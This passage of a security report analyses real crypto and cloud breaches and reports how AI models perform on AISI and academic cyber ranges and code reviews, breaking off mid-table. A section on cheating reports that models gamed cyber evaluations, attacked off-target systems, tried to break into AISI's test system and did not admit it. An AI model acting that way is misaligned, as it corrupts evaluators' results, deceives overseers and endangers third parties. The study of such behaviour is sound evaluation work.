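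In March 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 77% of the money was still traceable, according to *Safe Wallet Reveals Bybit Hack Details, and Calls for Community Action*. That is roughly $1.1 billion. "Traceable" means that people could follow the coins on the public ledger, not that Bybit had recovered them.

Nobody seriously disputes the sequence of events. Sygnia's investigators found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure, DL News reports, and Safe said it had found no vulnerability in its contracts or source code. Both statements can be true because the weaknesses were on Safe's servers and in the employees' reliance on one screen, so an audit of the contracts would have found nothing wrong.

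A configuration review at Safe could have checked whether one developer's login was enough to change the live website, and how long such a login lasted. An adversary simulation could have started from the laptop with the goal of showing a customer a false transaction. Bybit couldn't have ordered either of these without Safe's consent, but it could have tested its own staff. A tester could have prepared a harmless transaction, shown the signers a description that didn't match it, and watched whether anyone checked on a separate device. That test would have exposed the last weakness without anyone needing to work out how an attacker might get into Safe.

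The exchange Drift, which runs on the Solana blockchain, lost its money through approvals too, but the deception lasted much longer:

1. From autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries. They deposited more than $1 million of their own money and discussed trading strategies for months. Drift (2026) points out that real trading firms behave in the same way.
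2. They shared a code repository and a trial version of a wallet app, which may have infected two contributors' devices. One possibility is a known flaw in two popular code editors, where merely opening a folder could run an attacker's program.
3. By 30 March, they had approvals from two of the five members of the council that controls the exchange. They used a Solana feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it, whereas ordinary ones soon expire.
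4. On 1 April, they submitted these transactions and became the exchange's administrator within minutes. Two approvals were enough, and there was no waiting period.
5. As administrator, they had the exchange accept a token of their own as collateral, inflated its price, relaxed the withdrawal limits and borrowed the valuable assets, as BlockSec describes.

Reported losses range from $280 million to $296 million. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* used the lower figure a day after the theft, while Drift later listed stolen assets worth $295.7 million. In April, Drift linked the attack with medium to high confidence to a North Korean group that Mandiant tracks as UNC4736. In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant had conclusively attributed it to another North Korean group, UNC6862.

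Drift says that no bug in its programs was involved. An auditor might have noted that an administrator could list any token and lift every limit, but that permission was working as intended. A configuration review could have gone further by examining the two-of-five rule and the missing delay, which BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature* identifies as the critical failure. That post is on a vendor's forum, so it is a weak source. A two-day delay would have given the other three council members time to notice the takeover.

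A technical simulation could have started with two approvals and shown, on a copy of the blockchain, that they were enough to take over the whole exchange. It couldn't have shown how hard the approvals were to get. To find that out, testers would have had to spend six months befriending people in person, including at conferences, where an AI agent would have been little help. Few employers would agree to have their staff deceived for so long.

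In a shorter test of staff, someone could pose as a business partner, send the council members a repository, and see who opens it on the device they use for approvals. Suppose the test shows that each of the five members has a 20% chance of being deceived, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are deceived is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 26%. Training that halves each member's chance to 10% reduces this to about 8%. Requiring three approvals instead of two, with no training, reduces it to about 6%. These numbers are invented, and people who are befriended together may be deceived together, which would make the third approval less valuable. Still, a company can raise the threshold in an afternoon, whereas training can't fully prevent people from trusting a pleasant business partner.

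### A way in through an AI tool

Vercel is a web hosting company, not a cryptocurrency company, but the sites it hosts can include the pages through which people use a contract. The theft from Bybit shows what an attacker can do by changing such a page.

According to Trend Micro (2026), the intrusion began in about February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool. The attackers obtained access tokens, which let one service act in a user's account at another without a password. Vercel (2026) reports that they took over the Google account of a Vercel employee who used the tool, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into an internal system. There they decrypted the *environment variables* that customers hadn't marked as sensitive, a step that was optional. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it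 starts, and they often include passwords and keys.

Each step relied on access that somebody had granted for convenience, as with the marketing account at the ticket company. The attackers took keys rather than money, so the potential harm depended on what the keys opened and how quickly customers replaced them. Trend Micro reports that the breach affected a limited but undisclosed number of customer projects. People who claimed to have the data reportedly demanded a $2 million ransom, which is not an estimate of the loss.

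A contract audit would have had nothing to examine. A configuration review could have listed the outside tools with access to employees' accounts and checked what each of those accounts could reach. An assumed-breach test would probably have been the most informative. It would have started from an ordinary employee's account, where the attackers entered Vercel, and could have shown whether the separate permissions combined into a route to customers' keys. Testers starting from outside would have had to break into Context.ai first, which Vercel couldn't authorise. Testing whether staff could be tricked looks less useful, since the attackers didn't need to trick the Vercel employee.

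It is well documented that the attackers in this case came in through an AI company, Context.ai, but the same route would have worked if the company had made calendar software. The claim that the attackers used AI themselves rests only on the suspicion of Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch.

### How much money is lost outside contract code

SEAL concludes from the Kelp theft that attackers have moved beyond smart contracts and that a code audit is no longer enough. SEAL has some interest in this conclusion because it offers its own certification. A stronger claim is that most stolen money is now lost outside contract code. Ideally, we would test that claim on a complete record of thefts sorted by cause, but the largest thefts are so large that they nearly settle it for 2026.

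On 29 October 2026, attackers moved about $6.36 billion out of the wallets of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. The figure is from the analysis firm TRM Labs, reported in IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. TRM Labs says the attackers had compromised the system that authorises transactions, according to Financial Express' *Binance hack*. Binance found no evidence of a leaked wallet key. It first blamed an engineer's laptop and later found more points of entry, but had not published the exact cause in the days after the theft.

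Binance, Drift and Kelp together lost about $6.9 billion. Thefts through flaws in contract code would have to total more than that to make up most of the money stolen in 2026, which would take about 29,000 thefts the size of the one from Hyperbridge. So contract code flaws almost certainly did not account for most of the money stolen that year, unless the Binance investigation turns up something unexpected.

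The evidence for 2025 is weaker than for 2026. Contract flaws would have had to cost more than the $1.4 billion that Bybit lost. That loss was about two and a half times the $550.1 million that AI models took in simulation on SCONE-bench, but the benchmark isn't a full record of thefts.

These totals also count stolen funds at face value, including any that were frozen. TRM Labs counted about $2.7 billion of the Binance money as frozen, mainly because the companies that issue some of the stolen tokens can block them. The attackers still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no company can freeze.

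The low share of losses from flawed code doesn't mean a small project should worry less about its own code. Binance and Bybit are exchanges that hold customers' money in wallets, and nobody expected a contract audit to protect most of their business. Two such thefts can dominate total losses even if flawed contracts cause far more thefts. Audits may also be partly why the share is low, because thieves who find the contracts well defended will look for an easier way in. A team that dropped its audits in response would make its contracts easier to attack again.

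### Hindsight

Investigators trace a breach back from the theft, so their reports include only the steps that led to the money. A tester has to find those steps beforehand, among hundreds of settings and permissions that don't lead to any money. For each breach, the table gives a finding that a tester could have reported the week before and a reason the owner might have given for not fixing it. The reasons are invented, but they resemble the ones the consultant gave at the clinics.

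| Breach | What a tester could have reported | Why the owner might have done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbridge | A proof about an entry outside the list passes | No good reason, once the tester has shown a forged message passing |
| Kelp DAO | One verifier can release all the money | The verifier belongs to the company that built the system |
| Bybit | Signers don't check transactions on a second device | The website comes from a reputable supplier |
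| Drift | Two people can take over the exchange at once | Both would have to make the same mistake |
| Vercel | An outside tool can act in an employee's account | The employee finds it useful, and many companies allow such tools |

Kelp's setting was also common. CoinDesk cites data from Dune, a blockchain analysis service, showing that 47% of about 2,665 active LayerZero applications, or about 1,250, relied on a single verifier around the time of the theft. This attack robbed one of them. A reviewer who had warned them all would have seemed a nuisance to the rest, but the warning would have been right, because a second verifier costs little compared with the funds a forged message can steal. OpenZeppelin notes that the single-verifier setup appeared even in default reference materials, which made it look like a normal choice.

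In this case someone may have given the warning. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had audited LayerZero, says he reported the same pattern of attack to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and that LayerZero rejected the report. LayerZero's spokesperson told CoinDesk that single-verifier setups were outside the programme's scope, because otherwise anyone could set up an unsafe application, attack it themselves and collect the reward. That rule is sensible for a bounty, but it left no channel for reports about the setting.

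Early accounts of a breach are a poor basis for judging what a test would have found. The day after the Drift theft, the attackers' preparations were known to go back a little over a week, to 23 March. Within days, they were known to go back six months. In its statement of 19 April, LayerZero praised its strict limits on access and didn't mention the developer's laptop. A month later, the list of repairs included removing administrator-like rights from developers. A test designed around the first account of either breach would have left out the step where the attackers got in.

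A fairer trial would give testers a system as it was before a theft, along with many similar systems that had not been robbed, and count both the real attack routes and the false alarms they reported. Xiao and colleagues came close by searching 2,849 contracts, but nobody can restore LayerZero's cloud account or the personal relationships at Drift to their state before the thefts.

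## Results in purpose-built test networks

Testers can reset a practice network and have a model try the same attack again, so they can count how often it succeeds. Many of the published counts come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built a test network called The Last Ones that imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second test network, Cooling Tower, is the target of a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Industrial control systems run physical equipment, but parts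 of this network are ordinary IT.

In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network. Nobody monitors for intruders, no security software blocks the model, and it isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the total.

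Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower and did not complete it, so AISI learned little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts but also failed on Cooling Tower.

These figures were soon out of date. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5's figure for The Last Ones had risen to 3 of 10. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it completed The Last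 Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. By then, four other publicly released models had completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026).

A small gain in reliability at each step could explain a rise from three completions to six. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete 30% of its attempts, and a 98.4% chance to complete 60%.

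### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). A model with a true rate of 7% would still complete three or more of ten attempts about 3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would complete three or fewer about as rarely. The table gives the intervals for several results on The Last Ones.

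| Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed attempts | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Best of the four other released models | July | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

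The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap substantially. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, there would be a 37% chance of a split at least as uneven as three and six. The completion counts are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better at this attack, and the rise from two to three for GPT-5.5 is no real evidence of a difference.

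The exact success rate may not matter much to someone defending a network. An attacker with a 30% chance per try has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.7¹⁰). With a 60% chance per try, the chance is 99.99%.

Failures are even harder to interpret. A model that completes an attack 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row about once in twenty sets of ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%). So zero out of ten still allows a success rate of 26%. (The table gives 31% because its intervals use a stricter cut-off of 2.5% at each end.)

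Cooling Tower resisted attack in April, but a newer checkpoint got through within weeks. AISI's experts had put a way through in the network from the start. The newer checkpoint may have been better, or the earlier one may have been unlucky. If the two were equally good and had ten attempts each, three total successes would all have gone to the same checkpoint 21% of the time. Either way, the April failure was weak evidence that the network was secure. The owner of a real network doesn't know whether there is a way through, and may mistake a failed attack for proof that there isn't.

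These intervals also cover only the variation between a model's attempts on the same network. Ten attempts on The Last Ones are still a sample of one network. A hundred more would give a more precise estimate of the model's success rate there, but would not help predict how it would do on a network with different weaknesses.

### Why a larger token budget changes the result

Each attempt on The Last Ones is limited to 100 million tokens, counting both input and output. The input includes the earlier work that the scaffold resends with every call. If calls average 100,000 tokens, the limit allows about 1,000 calls, or 31 per step.

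AISI often limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. But no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. At the lower limit, AISI would have recorded no completions, and readers might have concluded that none of the models could carry out the attack.

AISI finds that a task that takes a skilled person an hour typically takes an agent millions of tokens, so an attack that would take that person 20 hours was likely to need tens of millions. A larger token budget also lets an agent explore, notice mistakes and recover from them, whereas a smaller one would run out before the agent could recover.

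*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

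In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where larger token budgets stop improving results, using five attempts by each of five models on The Last Ones. Three models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete the remaining steps. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, after completing most of the steps on average. They counted a model as levelling off if, at its current pace, ten times the budget would add less than one percentage point, or about a third of a step on this range.

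That result is somewhat at odds with AISI's other reports. In April, AISI expected the earlier checkpoint to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and in May it said the same of recent models in general. Five attempts are too few to show whether the newer checkpoint has levelled off. If it has, something other than a shortage of tokens is causing its remaining failures.

Results also depend on how testers divide the token budget. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million, and may be the better choice on a short task. On The Last Ones, all ten would fail, because every completed run needed at least 30 million tokens. In tests on software, mathematics and medicine, McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that several short attempts helped least when an agent had to work inside a system that kept the effects of its earlier actions, as an attacker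 moving through a network must.

A low token limit also hides progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before the strongest models' success rate falls below 80%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased its estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolated, since the longest task in the set in May took 12 hours.

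The larger budgets are still cheap compared with human testing. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $85 per attempt, a model that completed three out of ten would cost $283 per completed attack. The models that complete The Last Ones may cost more to run, but 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000 to $6,000 at the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms charge.

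### Models that anyone can download

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are *closed-weight* models, so people can use them only through services their developers control. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. The time open-weight models take to match closed-weight ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers get unrestricted use of similar abilities. AISI puts this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

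The lower figure comes from AISI's short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the comparison on cyber ranges weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long attack going.

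Kimi K3's estimated lag behind closed models depends on the measure. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by a closed model. But it reached only step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which is five months older. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. A single completion in ten attempts can easily be luck, so the average is probably the better measure.

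The joint test of Kimi K3 also showed a difference between chaining weaknesses within one program and chaining them across a network. In each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, a model must turn a known vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into a working exploit. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, according to CAISI. Yet Kimi K3 had found its way through an entire practice network. A model's poor results on browser exploits are therefore weak evidence that it can't break into a company network where passwords are left in shared folders.

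Open models can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that a full attempt on The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. However, DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, and repeating the attempt doesn't help if it fails at the same step every time.

### AgentCyberRange: decoys and some defences

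Almost every real network has many machines that are of no use to an attacker. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this in eight imitation company networks with 156 internal machines, of which 113 are decoys and 43 are part of an attack chain. The agent gets only the address of an entry point, so it has to break into the first machine itself, usually through a web or network service. In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with access.

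The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested six models in coding scaffolds. Each model had three attempts per network, each limited to 500 steps and two hours. GPT-5.5 had the highest average success rate, at 31.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 15.0%. The Opus 4.7 figure excludes 12 attempts that ended when the model refused to continue on safety grounds. A program checked successes by looking for a file that the agent had to leave on each captured machine, much as AEGIS does.

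Results varied a lot between attempts. In one, GPT-5.5 used a ready-made exploit against a vulnerable message server and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine. Its score rises to 43.9% if a success in any of the three attempts counts.

Liu and colleagues also gave the agents hints. A map of the network did little for several of them, because they still had to work out which machine had which weakness and how to reach it. When the hints named the specific vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3%. It still failed on more than half of the tasks, so finding the weaknesses was only part of its difficulty.

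One chain that no agent completed resembles the attack on the clinics. The agent first has to take over a company's internal wiki and find login details there for the system that stores the company's source code. It then has to read the code of another program to find and exploit an unpublished vulnerability. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it systematically for passwords, so they never reached the source code. A version of PentestGPT built for this kind of work also failed.

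One step of this chain is a code audit. An auditor who examined the last program might have found the same vulnerability, but not the login details in the wiki.

Some of the networks have defences, including antivirus software, honeypots (decoys that raise an alarm when attacked) and an AI defender that reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. When antivirus software deleted an agent's tool, the agent could often alter the tool and get back in. But agents also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The eight networks differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores wouldn't show how much the defences helped.

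### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

GPT-5.5 sometimes completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones but failed on most of the tasks set by Liu and colleagues. A success rate therefore means little without a measure of how hard the attack is. AISI gives one number for the whole attack, the hours an expert would need.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a more detailed measure. Before testing any model, the designers of an attack divide it into steps. They score each step, usually from 0 to 10, on how difficult it would be for a person in five areas: gathering information, finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, deceiving people and staying hidden. They also give the whole attack a single score for planning.

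Each extra point represents a large increase in difficulty, so the designers combine scores with a logarithmic formula instead of adding them. If a step needs two abilities with scores a and b, its score is ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1). For example, a step that requires writing an exploit (3.0) while staying hidden (1.9) scores 3.2. A similar formula combines the step scores into one score, and the designers then add a fifth of the planning score.

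Irregular applies this scoring method to a ten-step exercise that imitates APT29, a hacking group widely believed to belong to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step scores 3.4, in the "easy" band, which a newcomer to security research could manage. Planning scores 4.2 and adds 0.84 points. The whole attack scores 5.4, a medium difficulty that calls for an experienced researcher. The consultant at the clinics missed a similar combined effect when she rated each of five weaknesses low on its own.

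The formula is cruder than an attack graph because it accounts for dependencies between steps only through the planning score, which can normally add at most two points. The scores are also people's judgments of what people find hard. A model might read ten thousand help-desk tickets without difficulty and then fail at something a newcomer finds trivial. Irregular suggests looking at the scores for individual steps, which let testers see where a model gets stuck and what that step required.

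### Models that cheat

A count of successes can include some that a model achieved by breaking the rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations without being prompted to. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Some models searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems other than the target, and some probed the testing software for the answer.

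The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used a language model to look for cheating and that model may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than less capable ones.

In the most striking case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing system. This set off a security alert, but AISI's defences held.

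Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

In a set of only ten attempts, one undetected cheat is enough to inflate the score from two successes to three. Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its attempts across AISI's cyber tests. At that rate, ten attempts at The Last Ones would have a 56% chance of including at least one attempted cheat. The true figure could well be higher, since a long attack offers more opportunities to cheat than a short task.

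AISI says it reviews the records behind its published results by hand and knows of no successful cheating in them. The completion counts are therefore probably sound, unless the reviewers missed something. But the checking takes time, and it can't always make a result reliable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

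A company that orders a simulated attack risks harm to others as well as a wrong score, because a model that ignores the scope of the test may attack somebody else. In July 2026, agents took action against real people and organisations during range tests for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access (described later).

### Undefended networks and defended companies

These counts come from an undefended network, so they may be a poor guide to attacks on a company with alarms and a security team. AISI largely agrees. In April, it concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. CAISI adds that the builders of The Last Ones deliberately included an attack path, so a model that keeps looking has one to find.

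Active defenders would lower these success rates considerably. If they had a 5% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would go unnoticed, and a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. Failed attempts would raise alarms too, so the 97% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries holds only if nobody reacts to the failures.

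Some evidence suggests that models are improving more slowly at staying hidden than at attacking. When Irregular tested OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra on short, separate tasks, the model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but still judges that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Many real systems are not fully hardened, and the regulators behind CBEST keep finding weak identity controls even at important financial firms.

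Better evidence would come from AISI's own ranges with defenders added. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and staff or software responding to incidents in real time. AISI had not announced results from one in the title of any blog post up to 26 October 2026.

The objection matters less to a company that wants to find its own weaknesses. It can tell its security team to let the test continue after an alarm, and so learn about attack routes that the team would otherwise have cut off. A more relevant limitation for such a company is that experts planted the weaknesses in the practice networks. A model's success rate on The Last Ones doesn't show whether it would find weaknesses that nobody planted, or whether someone reading the network's code and settings would have found the weaknesses with less work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*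 describes a test closer to the company's situation, in which models searched AISI's own cloud platform.

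## Results on working systems, compared with code review

In July 2026, AISI published the results of a two-week exercise in which its staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in the cloud platform where its researchers work. Nobody had planted any. The staff tried three methods on the same system, including having a model read the source code, so the exercise allows a rare direct comparison between code review and attacking the system.

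### Three methods on one cloud platform

The staff tested a *staging* copy of the platform, a separate installation where engineers try out changes. It held no real data, so an agent's mistakes couldn't leak or destroy any. It had the same defences as the live platform, and AISI says the findings applied equally to both.

In this assumed-breach test, the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. The attacker's goals were to gain further rights, reach other researchers' data and steal login credentials.

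| Method | What the model did | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | Read the platform's private code as a security reviewer | Pointed a commercial coding agent at the code | The most "high" and "critical" reports, and the most noise |
| Autonomous probing | Attacked the staging copy on its own | Built the test environment beforehand | A five-step chain to other users' data |
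| Guided probing | Attacked the staging copy under supervision | Approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand | The same misconfiguration |

An experienced engineer who knew the code went through the reports from the code review. Many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or no attacker could have exploited them in practice. Some were compromises the engineers had made on purpose, and others were already prevented by code the model hadn't checked. Sorting the reports took the judgement of the most experienced engineers, so code review took the most human time even though it was the easiest method to start.

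Both kinds of probing found a misconfiguration in how the platform keeps its users apart. In five steps, an ordinary researcher could exploit it to reach other people's running work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

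The whole exercise used less than £1,000 (about $1,300) in tokens. At the $100 to $300 an hour that testing firms charge, $1,300 would buy 4 to 13 hours of a specialist's time. But the full test cost more, because the token figure excludes the salaries of AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams, who all took part.

This is the best evidence so far that attacking a system can uncover problems that reading its code doesn't, but it is weaker than it first looks. AISI doesn't say that the code review missed all five steps. The model may have reported one or two of them among the false alarms without connecting them, much as the consultant did at the clinics. The comparison also favours probing because AISI put the least effort into setting up the code review. A more carefully designed review might have produced fewer false alarms.

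On the other hand, the model that read the code had an advantage over many auditors because the code contained many of the platform's settings. AISI's engineers built the platform with a toolkit for describing servers, networks and permissions in Python. The ticket company's auditors never saw the marketing account's permissions, but this model could probably have seen at least some of the settings involved. If it still missed the route, it probably had more trouble combining settings than finding them.

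AISI's account shows which method was noisiest but not by how much, because AISI didn't publish how many reports each method produced or how many were false. It also didn't publish how many attempts the agent needed.

### Reading code across nine government organisations

The UK government had already tried code review on a larger scale. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations, helped by specialists from AISI, used frontier models to examine public code. The centre is a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

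The teams reported 407 findings and used £13,000 worth of tokens, or about £32 per finding. The most serious weaknesses could have let outsiders bypass a login, read data or run their own code on government machines. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

But the organisations already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other controls in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* later reported that the hackathons had found over 400 software flaws, which were then patched. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says only that departments patched the critical and high-risk problems they judged exploitable.

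The centre let each team build its own tools and describes three of the results. One team passed every repository (a project's store of code) through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions. One agent lowered a finding's rating after discovering that a backup mechanism was in place. The model that reviewed AISI's code had often skipped this kind of check. A team member still checked every line, confirmed that outsiders could reach the weakness, and dealt with the false alarms.

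Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave a model the ranked results as leads. The model then read the source code, a group of agents tried to join the findings into attack paths, and a final stage checked whether the findings were valid. A third group turned its experience from an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions, so that different people would review each repository in the same way.

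The flaw that the centre describes in most detail was in a build system. Many projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, run automatic jobs when somebody proposes a change. Proposals from unknown people normally face extra restrictions. But in a repository behind an important government service, an old job started when somebody commented on a proposal, and the restrictions didn't cover comments. The job copied text from the comment into a step where the build machine could run it as code. This gave an outsider control of the machine and potentially of an access token that the job used. With the token, the outsider might have been able to approve changes, become a trusted contributor and collect more secrets.

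That is an attack chain through infrastructure, and the hackathon found it by reading code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also reports that models traced vulnerabilities from one service into another, which it says traditional scanners can't do. Code review, like simulated attacks, can therefore find routes through infrastructure, if that infrastructure is described in files. Build jobs usually are, as are many cloud permissions. But no repository contains the password that an employee reuses on a hobby forum or the login session that a developer left open.

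UK government guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, argues that the risk to a working service depends more on its design, deployment, settings and access controls than on whether outsiders can read the code. Some of those settings are visible only on the running service, so the hackathon teams could not have seen them in the repositories they examined.

The centre concludes that the design of the pipeline matters most and that many recent models perform about equally well at scanning code. It doesn't publish a controlled comparison, so this conclusion rests mainly on what the teams noticed. AISI likewise found that every model it used identified something worth fixing, but that only the most capable ones linked several flaws into an attack. The choice of model may therefore matter more for chaining weaknesses than for finding individual ones.

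For the second phase, the centre planned to include more departments and code that the government doesn't publish. The effort had grown a good deal by December. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that AI tools found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities in 18 government departments during a pilot called Project Dromos. The government is providing another £24 million to expand this work.

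Most of the evidence suggests that these results come from a larger code review, though they look like results from working systems. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI* (Moise, 2026), citing UK Parliament documents, reports that two pilots together found 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, or about 2.5 per repository. If the hackathons were one of the two pilots, the other contributed about 945. The reports give no count of the weaknesses that anyone combined into a working attack. In October, WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) had described the pilots' results as more than a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities, but later headlines dropped the word "potential".

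### An AI agent among ten professional testers

No one compared the government's models with human testers working on the same code. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison on a live network, the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were reachable only through a private connection. Nobody added or removed machines for the test.

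The researchers recruited ten professionals, paid them $2,000 each, and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also tested six existing AI agent set-ups and two versions of a new scaffold called ARTEMIS. Each professional received an account with a student's permissions, so this was partly an assumed-breach test. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten hours.

ARTEMIS first generates a long list of tasks, which a supervising model gives to helper agents. When a scan finds something interesting, a helper can investigate while the supervisor continues its work. Up to eight helpers worked at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor judges its work finished, the scaffold summarises the work so far and starts a new session.

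The researchers gave each valid vulnerability points for technical difficulty and for severity. A critical vulnerability earned 8 points for severity, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. Testers received full points for technical difficulty if they exploited the vulnerability, and a fifth less if they only confirmed that it existed.

| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Total score |
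|---|---|---|---|
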